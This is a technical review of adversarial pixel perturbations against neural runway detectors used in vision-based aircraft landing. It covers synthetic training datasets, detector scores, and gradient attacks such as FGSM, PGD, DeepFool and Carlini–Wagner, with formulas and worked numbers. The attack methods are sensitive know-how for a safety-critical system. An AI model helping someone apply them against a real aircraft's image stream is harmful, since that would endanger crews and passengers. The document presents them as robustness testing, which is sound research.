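# Digital adversarial perturbations against neural runway detectors trained on synthetic approach imagery

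## How a runway detector works and what a pixel attack changes

A vision-based landing system uses images from a forward-facing camera to estimate an aircraft's position relative to a runway. Engineers want such systems as a backup for satellite navigation and for the radio beams of the Instrument Landing System, and as a guide into airports that have no such beams. A neural network usually finds the runway in the image. Neural networks that process images are known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small, calculated changes to the pixel values that can make the output wrong without a person noticing any change in the image. A digital attack alters the pixel values directly and leaves the scene in front of the camera unchanged.

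Researchers have run digital attacks on runway networks only a few times. Most of the evidence on how detectors behave under attack comes from other kinds of scenes, so it may not fully apply to runways.

### From the camera frame to a position

Take a single frame from an approach. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, present the second version of LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset of mostly synthetic approach images that first appeared in 2023. Their virtual camera has a 60° field of view and produces images of 1024×1024 pixels, and their approaches begin 6,000 m before the threshold, the line where the landing surface starts. Some trigonometry gives the size of the target. From a 3° descent path at 6,000 m, a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long fills about 7 pixels across and 16 pixels down. At 280 m, where their approach segment ends, it fills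 roughly 140 by 90. (These figures assume a level aircraft on the centreline; banking makes the box broader.)

The frame often changes size before it reaches the network. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, scale and pad every frame of real approach footage to 1024×1024 pixels. The synthetic images in the first LARD release measure 2448×2648 pixels (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025, *LARD*). Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, reduced such images to 256×256, at which size a runway originally 20 pixels wide keeps about 2 of them. Shrinking also blends neighbouring pixels, which can wash out part of a perturbation added to the full frame. Perturbing the resized image avoids that complication but assumes that the attacker can alter the image after resizing.

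Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) describe a three-stage process in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. First, a detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to it. A second network then finds features inside the crop, typically the four runway corners. Finally, a geometric routine calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. Published systems vary these stages. The system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) uses the detector to roughly locate and mask the runway before looking for precise landmarks. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, get the box and the corners from one network in a single pass.

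The networks in these chains return different outputs, which give an attacker different targets. A box detector of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family returns a long list of candidate boxes. Each has four coordinates and an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. Many detectors multiply objectness by a class probability to get the final confidence. Since the candidates overlap heavily, non-maximum suppression keeps only the most confident box in each overlapping group, and a threshold then removes boxes with low confidence. A perturbation can therefore make the detector miss a runway without moving any box, by lowering the confidence below the threshold.

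A segmentation network returns a mask that labels every pixel as runway or not runway. It gives no single score for whether a runway is present, and later software has to fit edges or corners to the mask's outline. A keypoint network returns the corners as image coordinates, often with a score for whether each one is visible. The two designs can overlap. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes a landing system that uses a U-Net, an architecture best known for producing masks, to find keypoints. Fritsch and his co-authors add whole lines, such as the runway's sides, to the outputs because the near corners slide out of the frame late in the approach. In their training images, 94% of the lines were visible, compared with 85% of the corners.

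The last stage is the PnP (Perspective-n-Point) solver. It computes where the camera must have been, given the pixel positions of the corners, their known ground coordinates and the properties of the camera. The solver contains no neural network, but it passes on any errors the networks make. Theau and Ducoffe measured the effect on 1,000 clean LARD 2.0 images. With the true corners, a standard solver put the aircraft a median of 69.6 m from its real position. With corners predicted by a trained YOLOv8-Pose network, the median rose to 201.3 m, almost three times as far, even though none of the images had been attacked.

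A simplified calculation shows why distance makes this worse. Suppose the system judged range from the apparent width of the runway alone. With the camera above, a 45 m runway at 6,000 m is 6.65 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error in that width moves the estimate to about 5,200 m or 7,100 m. At 280 m, the same error changes the estimate by about 2 m. A real solver is more accurate because it uses all the corners together, but its error still grows with distance. A flight system can also smooth its estimates over successive frames, so an error in one frame need not reach the autopilot.

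### What ε permits

An adversarial perturbation needs a size limit, or the attacker could simply paint the runway over. The usual limit is ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, and the rule is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

with x′ still inside the valid range of pixel values. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the limit applies to each. It puts no cap on how many of them change, and the attacker may alter the sky, the grass and the runway all at once.

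An ε value can be interpreted only if its scale is known. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while most network code divides by 255 and works from 0 to 1. An ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale is therefore 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, and an ε of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale is 2.55 levels on the 0–255 scale. Confusing the two changes the strength of an attack by a factor of 255. The largest ε in the noise tests of Cohen and colleagues was 0.002, which on a 0–1 scale is about half a level, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. The network's input can contain a change that small, but rounding to whole levels would remove it or turn it into a full step.

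A perturbation of a few levels in 255 can make a detector fail even if it tolerates camera noise of the same size, because the effects of the computed changes add up. Suppose the detector's confidence responds to pixel value i at a rate gᵢ, and the response is close to linear over such a short range. An attacker who knows the rates can shift every value in the direction that lowers the confidence, reducing it by up to ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Random noise of the same size raises the confidence through some values and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels. A 1024×1024 colour image has 3,145,728 values. If they all had equally large rates, the computed perturbation would have about 1,800 times the effect of typical noise (the square root of the number of values). No real detector responds so evenly, or linearly for long, so this factor is only an illustration.

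### What the attacker knows and has to reach

The attacker needs the network itself to know the rates gᵢ. A white-box attack uses the network's weights and its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. A black-box attack works without the weights or gradients, either by observing how the network's outputs respond to trial images or by using a substitute network and relying on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation computed on one network also works against another. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) also name a grey-box category between the two in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, whose experiments used LARD.

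The same division applies to testing tools. Theau and Ducoffe used two methods to search for damaging camera rolls and contrast changes. One used gradients, which required a differentiable version of the PnP solver. The other used only the final position error, so it works with any solver.

A digital attacker needs both knowledge of the network and write access to the image stream between the sensor and the network's input. That access could be through the camera's software, the data link to the computer, the memory that holds the frame, or the code that resizes it. The perturbation must also work on the frame it is added to, so the attacker must either compute a new one several times a second, on hardware fast enough to do so, or prepare one in advance that works on many frames.

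An intruder with that much access could use cruder methods, such as feeding the network a recording of a different approach or overwriting the computed position. A small ε helps hide the attack from a pilot watching the camera picture or a program that checks image quality. The small-ε digital attack is therefore rather contrived as a description of a likely crime against an airliner, and is better justified as a test.

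A test flight or a held-out set of images shows a network's average performance on the images collected. Safety assessment in aviation also considers the worst case. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), which examines a prototype from Airbus, notes that certification authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency might require confirmed robustness before they approve a model. One such requirement, stated by Cohen and colleagues, is that the most confident box must keep at least a chosen overlap with the true runway box for every image in the permitted set of changes. They regard this stability as a minimal requirement for any confidence in the system. An attack is a search for a counterexample. One successful perturbation proves that the requirement fails for that image, but a failed search may only mean that the search was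 weak. Showing that no counterexample exists takes a certified bound, which is a proof covering every perturbation in the set.

Researchers were deliberately searching for failures before the runway datasets existed. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used reinforcement learning to find the most likely image disturbances that would make a network steer a simulated taxiing aircraft off the runway. The search succeeded, and showed that the network was more vulnerable at the gaps between the painted centreline dashes. That network steered on the ground and did not detect runways from the air, so the result is only weak evidence of how a landing detector would perform. It does show that this kind of search can help engineers locate a network's weaknesses.

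Theau and Ducoffe object to pixel-wise limits altogether. They call such noise abstract and argue that validation should use changes an aircraft actually meets, such as banking or a shift in light. They are right if the question is how often a system will fail in service. Natural noise almost never lines up with the worst-case direction, so a successful attack at some ε doesn't give a failure rate. But an ε-limited attack does measure how close a correct answer lies to a wrong one. If changing pixel values by two levels out of 255 makes a detector lose a clearly visible runway, the detector has learned something fragile, even if no one ever exploits it.

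### Missed, false and misplaced runways

An attack can make the detector miss the runway, report a false one, or misplace the real one. The detector misses the runway if the attack pushes the confidence of the correct box below the threshold. The solver then receives no input and the guidance stops, which a crew or a monitoring program can notice. The detector reports a false runway if the attack raises the score of a box on a road or a taxiway. This does the most damage when the false box has the highest confidence, since a chain like that of Theau and Ducoffe passes on only the top candidate. The solver would then match the corners of the wrong object to the ground coordinates of the real runway. The attack can also shift the box or corners of the real runway while the detector still finds it. This is probably the most dangerous of the three errors for an autopilot, because the chain goes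 on producing positions that may look plausible.

To count such failures one needs a measure of overlap. IoU, intersection over union, divides the area that two boxes or masks share by the area they cover together:

IoU = overlap ÷ (area of A + area of B − overlap).

IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. An evaluator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and counts a predicted box as a true positive if its IoU with a real runway box exceeds that threshold. Any other predicted box is a false positive, and a runway without a matching box is a false negative. A badly misplaced box therefore counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative.

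The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real runways that get a matching box. It depends on the IoU and confidence thresholds, so it is hard to interpret unless both are reported. It also doesn't account for false detections, which instead lower precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct.

mAP, mean average precision, combines the two. The evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence, walks down the list and records precision at each level of recall. Average precision is the mean of those values, commonly after replacing each with the best precision at that recall or any higher one. The "mean" in mAP runs over object classes, and with runways as the only class it changes nothing.

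An attack can lower mAP without changing the detection rate. Suppose a test set has three runways, and the detector returns four boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Using the 11 evenly spaced recall levels that Zouzou and colleagues describe, average precision is 0.91. If an attack raises the wrong box to the top of the list and changes nothing else, all three runways still have their boxes, so the detection rate stays at 100%, but average precision drops to 0.75. However, if an attack lowers every confidence by the same amount and no box falls below the threshold, mAP does not change, because the ranking stays the same.

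The IoU threshold matters just as much. mAP@50 uses a threshold of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On clean synthetic images, a YOLOv8 detector trained by Bougacha and colleagues had an mAP of 0.97 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75, and its mAP@50:95 was 0.70. The detector nearly always finds the runway but is noticeably worse at drawing a tight box around it. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly could therefore leave mAP@50 almost unchanged while greatly lowering the other two scores.

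How much a nudge costs depends on the size of the runway in the image. Suppose that a perturbation moves a perfect box 2 pixels to the right and 2 pixels down:

| True runway box (pixels) | Overlap after the shift | Combined area | IoU | Share of the true box still covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 8 | 18 × 6 = 108 | 212 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 200 × 80 | 198 × 78 = 15,444 | 16,556 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

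The small box barely counts as a detection at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.55, while the large one passes even at 0.9. These sizes are realistic. In the earlier example, the runway at 6,000 m measured 7 by 16 pixels. The same shift would reduce its IoU to 0.45, so it would count as missed even at a threshold of 0.5.

The last column matters for the next stage of the chain. Zouzou and colleagues note that the crop has to contain the whole runway, because position estimates become unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. They therefore call a detection robust only if the predicted box completely covers the true box and also has a high enough IoU. Both shifted boxes fail this test, including the one with an IoU of 0.93, because each cuts a strip off the left and top edges, where corners can lie. A margin around the crop would be a simple fix for this particular error, and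 Zouzou and colleagues propose a statistical method for choosing one.

Corner scores depend even more strongly on the runway's size in the image. Fritsch and colleagues score a predicted corner with a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows relative to the object's area, and they count a corner as usable if it scores at least 0.5. With their tolerance setting and the box area in place of the object's area, a corner that is off by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically scores 0.82 on the 200×80 runway and practically zero on the 20×8 one. The score falls below 0.5 once the corner error exceeds about five pixels on the larger runway or about half a pixel on the smaller one.

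## Synthetic approach datasets and the networks trained on them

Photographs taken from the front of a landing airliner are scarce. Collecting them requires aircraft and permission, and someone then has to mark the runway in each one. Researchers therefore render most of their training images with software and compute where the runway lies in each image from its known coordinates. Much of the direct evidence on attacked runway networks, including the tests by Li and colleagues, comes from these rendered images, so the results depend on what the software draws and where the virtual aircraft flies.

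### From an aircraft position to a labelled image

Ducoffe and colleagues first published their description of LARD in April 2023. They defined a normal landing as an approach cone, a set of allowed ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft can be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 to 5,556 m) along the ground from the aiming point, which lies between two painted rectangles 300 m past the threshold. The line from the aircraft down to that point can slope between 2.2° and 3.8° and lie up to 4° to either side of the centreline. The nose can point up to 10° left or right of the runway heading and up to 8° below the horizon, and the wings can bank up to 10°.

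At the far end, these limits allow heights of roughly 213 to 369 m and a sideways offset of up to 389 m. At the near end, the aircraft would already have passed the threshold, and the runway's near corners would be out of view. A separate rule requires the whole runway to be visible, which presumably excludes that part of the range.

Ducoffe and colleagues chose positions inside the cone by adding Gaussian noise to the middle of each range, so more images lie near an ideal approach than at the edges. They wanted a few hundred images per runway. Thousands would have been nearly identical, which encourages overfitting, while a few dozen would have missed unusual combinations and required locating the corners of many more runways. A script writes the positions to a scenario file, and Google Earth Studio, an animation tool based on Google's satellite imagery, renders a frame for each. Google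 does not disclose how the tool combines and adapts the satellite images, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that this processing could introduce synthetic biases.

The labels come from geometry. Someone records the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners once, and the generator projects them into every frame. Let P be the position of a corner, C the position of the camera, and R the rotation given by the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. The corner's position relative to the camera is

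(X, Y, Z) = R(P − C),

with X pointing right, Y down and Z forward. Its pixel coordinates are

u = u₀ + f·X/Z and v = v₀ + f·Y/Z,

where (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. The focal length in pixels, f, is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view.

For the LARD 2.0 camera described earlier, f is about 887. If a level aircraft is on the centreline, 6,000 m before the threshold and 330 m up, the near right corner of a 45 m wide runway appears 3.3 pixels right of the image centre and 48.8 pixels below it. If the runway is 3,000 m long, its far right corner appears 2.2 pixels right of the centre and 32.5 pixels below it.

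This method is only as accurate as the recorded corners. A sideways error of 5 m moves the label by 0.7 pixels at 6,000 m but by 16 pixels at 280 m. Bougacha and colleagues found this a serious problem in LARD 2.0 because they used five image sources, each of which places the same runway in a slightly different spot. The open database of corner coordinates they started from was also often wrong by a few metres.

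To correct it, they placed a virtual camera above each threshold, facing straight down, and trained a YOLOv11 detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the "piano", the painted stripes at the start of the runway. They then projected the detected corners back to ground coordinates to build a corrected database for each source. Attack tests also need this accuracy, since a misplaced label can produce a failure that the perturbation did not cause.

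### What the datasets contain

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *BARS*, took a different route from LARD and collected their images in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. Their images run from an altitude of 500 m down to the runway. BARS and the two versions of LARD differ in several ways that affect how to read an attack result:

| | LARD (2023 description) | BARS | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
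| Image source | Google Earth Studio | X-Plane | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Synthetic images | 16,654 | 10,256 | about 110,000 |
| Size in pixels | 2448×2648 | 1920×1080 | 1024×1024 |
| Airports | 16 for training, 40 for testing | about 40 | 260 |
| Split | 14,433 training, 2,221 test | 8,004 training, 1,002 validation, 1,250 test | about half the airports for training, half for testing |
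| Conditions | clear daylight | bright, dim and dark; no fog | clear daylight |

LARD has about 451 training images for each of 32 runways, but only about 28 test images for each of 79 others. Each image needs 300 pixels cropped from the top and bottom to remove a watermark, which leaves 2448×2048 pixels. *Vision-Based Landing Guidance Through Tracking and Orientation Estimation* describes approach videos rendered with LARD's generator to test a runway tracker.

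Papers report different numbers of real images in LARD. Ducoffe and colleagues describe 103 hand-labelled frames from landing videos, covering 38 runways, and explain that labelling took too long to include more. *YOLO-RWY* (2024), which presents a runway detector, reports more than 1,800, and *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,800. The public repository now also holds over 17,000 synthetic images, so the most likely explanation is that the dataset grew after its description appeared. A score on "the real LARD images" could therefore refer to either the 103 frames or the larger set.

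BARS has masks for three classes of object: the runway, the threshold marking and the aiming markings. Chen and colleagues used the fixed proportions of a runway to reduce manual labelling. They labelled all three classes in one image of a runway, converted the view to a flat plan, and measured the relative sizes and positions. In other images of that runway, they labelled only one class and computed the rest. They also removed images in which the runway was too far away to label, so the dataset lacks the hardest distant cases. They report only the number of images in each split, so the test set may show runways that also appear in training.

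The Runway Landing Dataset also comes mainly from X-Plane. It was published with VALNet, a segmentation network that builds on YOLOv8 to handle rotation and changes in runway size. According to Bougacha and colleagues, the dataset covers full landing sequences in varied weather. *Methods and Results*, a Carnegie Mellon University student project, notes that neither this dataset nor BARS records the aircraft's position and attitude. Researchers can therefore use them to measure how much an attack reduces a mask's overlap with the true runway, but not how many metres of position error it causes.

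LARD 2.0, from March 2026, has the widest range of image sources. Bougacha and colleagues divided the approach into three distance segments and drew ten positions uniformly from each, for every runway and source, so the edges of the approach cone are as well covered as the middle. Bank angles can reach 30° in the farthest segment and 10° in the nearest. The team discarded many images because the camera was inside a hill, the markings were missing or the runway surface was wavy, which left about 18,000 to 26,000 images per source.

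The new version also adds airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic, so it has to define which runways a detector should report. Bougacha and colleagues labelled those whose approach cone contained the aircraft, and flagged a second group for which the aircraft was just outside the cone. One YOLOv8 detector, trained on both groups, had an mAP@50 of 0.97 when both groups counted as correct and 0.87 when only the first did. The detections were the same, so the difference came entirely from the definition of a correct answer. A moderate attack could easily lower the score by as much, so the clean and attacked scores must use the same definition.

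### Clean scores by architecture

*YOLO-RWY* provides the broadest comparison of box detectors on LARD, with every network trained on synthetic images alone. YOLOv8n, a small member of the YOLO family with about 3 million parameters, had an mAP@50:95 of 0.754 on the synthetic test images. It outperformed versions of YOLOv3, v5, v6 and v7, as well as SSD, another single-pass detector, and Faster R-CNN, which proposes candidate regions before classifying them. Most of the YOLO versions were similarly small, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. The modified network that gives *YOLO-RWY* its name scored only slightly higher than YOLOv8n, at 0.760.

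Input size made a much larger difference than these modifications. In tests on a small onboard computer, increasing it from 640 to 1,280 pixels raised the modified network's score on real images from 0.578 to 0.707 but reduced its speed from 154 to 46 frames per second.

Chen and colleagues compared eleven segmentation networks on BARS. Their scores average over the three object classes and several IoU thresholds, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Small" means an area below 32×32 pixels. Five of the networks show how widely the results vary:

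| Network | mAP, all sizes | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 77.4 | 67.8 | 98.4 |
| DANCE | 72.2 | 58.1 | 88.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | 71.2 | 60.1 | 89.6 |
| YOLACT | 49.5 | 14.2 | 87.1 |
| PolarMask | 31.7 | 20.9 | 33.2 |

YOLACT and Mask R-CNN score nearly the same on large objects but differ by 46 points on small ones. Many of the small objects are aiming markings rather than distant runways, so the gap does not directly measure a difference in detection range. Mask2Former also had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues used Swin-L as its feature-extracting network and ResNet50 for the others. These scores are not comparable with those on LARD, which has different images, labels and classes.

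### When the image source changes

Scores on LARD fall sharply when real images replace synthetic ones. YOLOv8n's score dropped from 0.754 on synthetic images to 0.586 on ordinary real footage and 0.348 on difficult footage, which LARD keeps as a separate set of edge cases. The modified network scored higher on the difficult set, at 0.413, and further training on images that included ordinary real footage raised its score on that set to 0.579.

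A high score on synthetic images does not reliably predict which network will do best on real footage. *YOLO-RWY* tested several attention modules, which give more weight to certain image features. Five of them kept the synthetic score about level or slightly improved it, but lowered the score on every real test set. By contrast, random changes of colour, blur and weather during training, applied with a probability of 5%, lowered YOLOv8n's synthetic score from 0.754 to 0.749 but raised its score on the difficult real images from 0.348 to 0.381.

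A change of renderer can also greatly reduce detection performance, even when every image is synthetic. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLOv11 networks with the same architecture and settings: five on one image source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all sources. Because the training and test airports do not overlap, each network had to detect runways it had not seen before, even in images from a source it was trained on. All the generators use the same scenario file, so images of a given approach differ mainly in how the software rendered them.

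The network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, which Bougacha and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the simulator's 3D runway models and textures. Networks trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, did reasonably well on each other's images but worse on Flight Simulator and Google Earth. The Google Earth network generalised best of the five single-source networks, perhaps because its images combine satellite pictures with 3D buildings.

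Training on all five sources gave the best average score. Leaving one out never improved that average, although the network trained without Google Earth beat the full network on Flight Simulator images. The full network had more training images than any single-source network, so the variety of sources may not fully explain its advantage. Having too few training images does not explain the X-Plane network's weakness on other sources, since its training was evidently good enough for X-Plane images.

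This is a warning for anyone who relies on BARS or the Runway Landing Dataset, both of which come mostly or entirely from X-Plane, but it may not apply to every use of the simulator. Chigot and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on 10,000 daytime X-Plane 12 images covering 199 airports and tested it on 200 real photographs from eight airports absent from all the training sets. It had an mAP@50:95 of 59.0 out of 100. The same network scored 58.6 when trained on 1,000 real photographs from 19 airports and 65.3 when trained on both sets.

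The synthetic set was ten times as large and covered about ten times as many airports, so the near tie does not show that a simulator image is as useful for training as a photograph. The network was also pretrained on COCO, a general dataset of everyday photographs, and Chigot and colleagues suggest this helped it detect real runways.

The night tests showed a clearer benefit. Chigot and colleagues retrained the networks with a synthetic set in which half the images showed night approaches, then tested them on 200 real night photographs. The network trained only on real daytime photographs scored 15.2. All the networks trained with synthetic night images scored between 42.0 and 43.8, although no training set contained real night photographs. The highest score came from CARE, a method that trains the network to represent real and synthetic runways similarly. Its 0.4-point lead over simple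 mixing is too small, on 200 images, to show that it is better.

Airport location may matter more than light or weather. In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021), Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN networks, each on 8,000 X-Plane images of approaches to Lisbon, using positions broadcast by real flights. They tested the networks on sets that each changed one factor: time of day, roll, pitch, yaw, cloud or airport. Accuracy fell sharply at Paris-Orly and to a fraction of its Lisbon level at Hamad International Airport in Qatar. The other changes reduced accuracy far less, and Lindén and colleagues concluded that location was the most critical factor to vary.

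A network trained at a single airport cannot learn which features all runways share, so this is close to a worst case. The effect should be weaker with LARD's 16 training airports and weaker still with the roughly 130 in LARD 2.0. Lindén and colleagues also found that training first on synthetic images raised a detector's score on real landing videos from 78.5 to 79.5, but the gain was not statistically significant. All ten videos showed the same Swedish airport, so broader training had little room to help.

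### Why a change of source is not an attack

None of these losses measures how a detector would perform under attack. When X-Plane replaces Bing Maps, most pixel values change, many by far more than the few levels in 255 that a typical ε allows, but nobody chose those changes to make the network fail. A detector could work well on all five LARD 2.0 sources and still fail at an ε of 2 on the 0–255 scale, because none of its training images contained a computed perturbation. It is also possible for a detector to withstand that attack on images from its own source but fail on every unfamiliar renderer.

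The effect of an attack can only be measured against the detector's clean score on the same images. If an attack reduced YOLOv8n's score on the difficult real images from 0.348 to 0.20, the perturbation would account for that loss of 0.148, not for the whole difference from the synthetic score of 0.754. Attack results on synthetic images also do not show how much the same attack would lower the detector's score on real footage, where it may already be less confident.

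### Possible sources of fragility

The datasets suggest some reasons why runway detectors might be easy to attack, but the clean scores cannot confirm them. The most obvious is the small size of distant runways. In the *YOLO-RWY* experiments, accuracy fell as the runway got smaller and farther away. If the detector's confidence is also closer to the threshold there, a smaller perturbation would be enough to make it miss the runway. Comparing the loss in accuracy at the same ε across the three distance segments of LARD 2.0 would test this.

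The effect of resizing is harder to predict. Most runway boxes in LARD cover more than 25×25 pixels, but scaling a 2,448-pixel-wide image to 640 shrinks a 25-pixel-wide box to about 6.5 pixels. A larger input avoids some of that loss but gives the attacker more values to change, with 4.9 million in a 1280×1280 colour image compared with 1.2 million at 640×640. The added detail might make correct detections harder to disrupt, or the extra values might outweigh that benefit.

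Texture could matter because a small perturbation can alter fine surface detail but cannot change a runway's outline, so a network that relies on X-Plane's textures might be easier to attack than one that relies on shape. Training on images from several sources might reduce that reliance, or it might improve scores on unperturbed images without making the network less sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

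A small number of training airports might have a similar effect if the network learns to associate runways with particular surroundings, which the attacker can also alter. One could test this by training two networks on the same number of images, one with 16 airports and the other with 130, and attacking both at the same ε. A first test of the texture hypothesis would need no new training, because Bougacha and colleagues have released their eleven YOLOv11 networks. One could run the same attack on each and check whether the networks that perform worst on images from a new renderer also lose the most performance under attack.

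## White-box attacks on networks that draw a box around the runway

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) trained an SSD detector on LARD 2.0 and then attacked it using its own weights. The detector's mAP@50 fell from 95.1 out of 100 on clean images to 1.6 under the most damaging attack. That attack repeats a short gradient-based calculation, and many other attacks on detectors are variations of it.

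### One step along the gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. If gᵢ is the rate at which the loss L changes with pixel value i, a small change δ gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

Each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum and has its own limit of ε, so the attacker can choose every value separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

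x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Under the approximation, this raises the loss by ε Σ|gᵢ|, and no other change within the limit raises it more. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this attack in 2015 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it needs about as much computation as one training step on one image.

FGSM ignores the size of each gᵢ, so it changes the runway's threshold markings by the same amount as a patch of sky that barely affects the loss. This doesn't weaken the attack, because ε limits the change to each value rather than the total change.

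### Computed changes against random noise

A worked example with assumed numbers shows how much the signs matter. Suppose a detector takes 256×256 colour images, each with 196,608 values. The network produces a raw score z for the runway box, called a logit, and converts it to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose also that changing one pixel value from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) would move the logit by 0.001 on average.

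With ε = 4/255 on that scale, shifting every value in the harmful direction lowers the logit by 196,608 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 3.08. If the shifts have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is √196,608 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 0.007 (assuming all the rates are equal).

| Change to the image, ε = 4/255 | Change in logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 |
| Every value shifted against the gradient | −3.08 | 0.25 |
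| Random signs, typical result | ±0.007 | 0.88 |
| Random signs, most harmful of a million patterns | about −0.034 | 0.876 |

Assuming equal rates favours the computed attack in this comparison with random signs. If 1% of the values had a rate of 0.1 and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would still be 0.001 and the computed attack would still lower the logit by 3.08. Random signs would then typically move it by 0.07, which is ten times as much as with equal rates but still far too little to hide the runway.

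*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) compares a computed pattern with random noise on a YOLOv3 network that detects military and civilian vehicles, not runways, in infrared video. The computed pattern, with an ε of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, cut the network's average mAP@50 from 0.55 to 0.07. Uniform random noise with the same limit left it at 0.55.

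Shuffling the values of the computed pattern keeps the size of every change but destroys the arrangement. The shuffled pattern lowered the mAP only to 0.46, so most of the original pattern's damage came from its arrangement. The shuffled pattern still did more harm than uniform noise, perhaps because repeated sign steps push many values close to the limit, while uniform noise is smaller on average.

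A random-noise test cannot replace a white-box attack, because a runway detector can pass any practical number of noise trials at some ε and still fail at the same ε when an attacker uses the signs of the loss gradient to choose the perturbation.

Gradient search does better than random sampling for pixel changes, where the attacker has hundreds of thousands of values to set, but it may not when there are only a few. When Theau and Ducoffe searched for damaging camera rolls and contrast changes, the gradient method often did worse than random sampling. They attribute this to a loss with many local peaks, where a gradient search can get stuck. Random samples also cover the range fairly well when only one or two quantities vary.

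### Many small steps

FGSM trusts the linear approximation across the whole distance ε. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so signs that were right at the start can be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)].

The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest allowed value. For a per-pixel limit, this means clipping. Dai et al. (2024), in *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 6 on the 0–255 scale and took ten steps of 1. A pixel value of 100 could then end anywhere from 94 to 106. If its gradient kept the same sign, the value would reach the limit after six steps and stay there. If the sign flipped halfway, the value could move back, which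 is impossible in a single-step attack.

Dai et al. attacked detectors of aircraft, ships, bridges and other objects in overhead images. Their YOLOv4 network's mAP fell from 89.52% on clean images to 67.97% under FGSM and 7.05% under ten-step PGD. Both attacks followed an earlier study of driving scenes, so the gap between them is probably due mainly to the number of steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have made this detector look fairly robust.

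PGD usually starts from a randomly perturbed image, whereas iterated FGSM starts from the clean one. The random start can let the search escape an unhelpful starting point, but it did not help here. With the same loss, iterated FGSM reduced the mAP to 3.08% and PGD to 4.53%.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD try to cause the most damage with a change of fixed size. Two other well-known attacks, DeepFool (2016) and Carlini–Wagner (2017), instead search for a small change that is enough to cause a given amount of damage. They usually measure size with the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because this norm limits the total change, an attacker can alter a few values a lot or many values slightly.

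DeepFool treats the boundary between a right and a wrong answer as flat and steps straight to its nearest point. If z is the runway's logit and τ is the logit at the confidence threshold, the step is

δ = −(z − τ) · g / ‖g‖₂²,

where g now holds the rates at which z changes and ‖g‖₂ is its ℓ2 norm. The length of the step is (z − τ)/‖g‖₂. Since the boundary is not really flat, the attack recomputes the gradient and steps again until the answer changes.

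In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, and DeepFool's first step would change every value by about 2.6 levels out of 255. The ε of 4 levels was therefore larger than necessary. In the version where 1% of the values matter, DeepFool would change only those values, again by about 2.6 levels, and the ℓ2 norm of the step would fall from 4.5 to 0.45.

Carlini–Wagner turns the problem into a single minimisation of

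‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ),

where h is positive while the detector still gives the right answer and zero once it fails. If c is too small, the search prefers a tiny change that does not work. If c is too large, the search succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. For a missed runway, h could be the amount by which the runway's logit exceeds τ.

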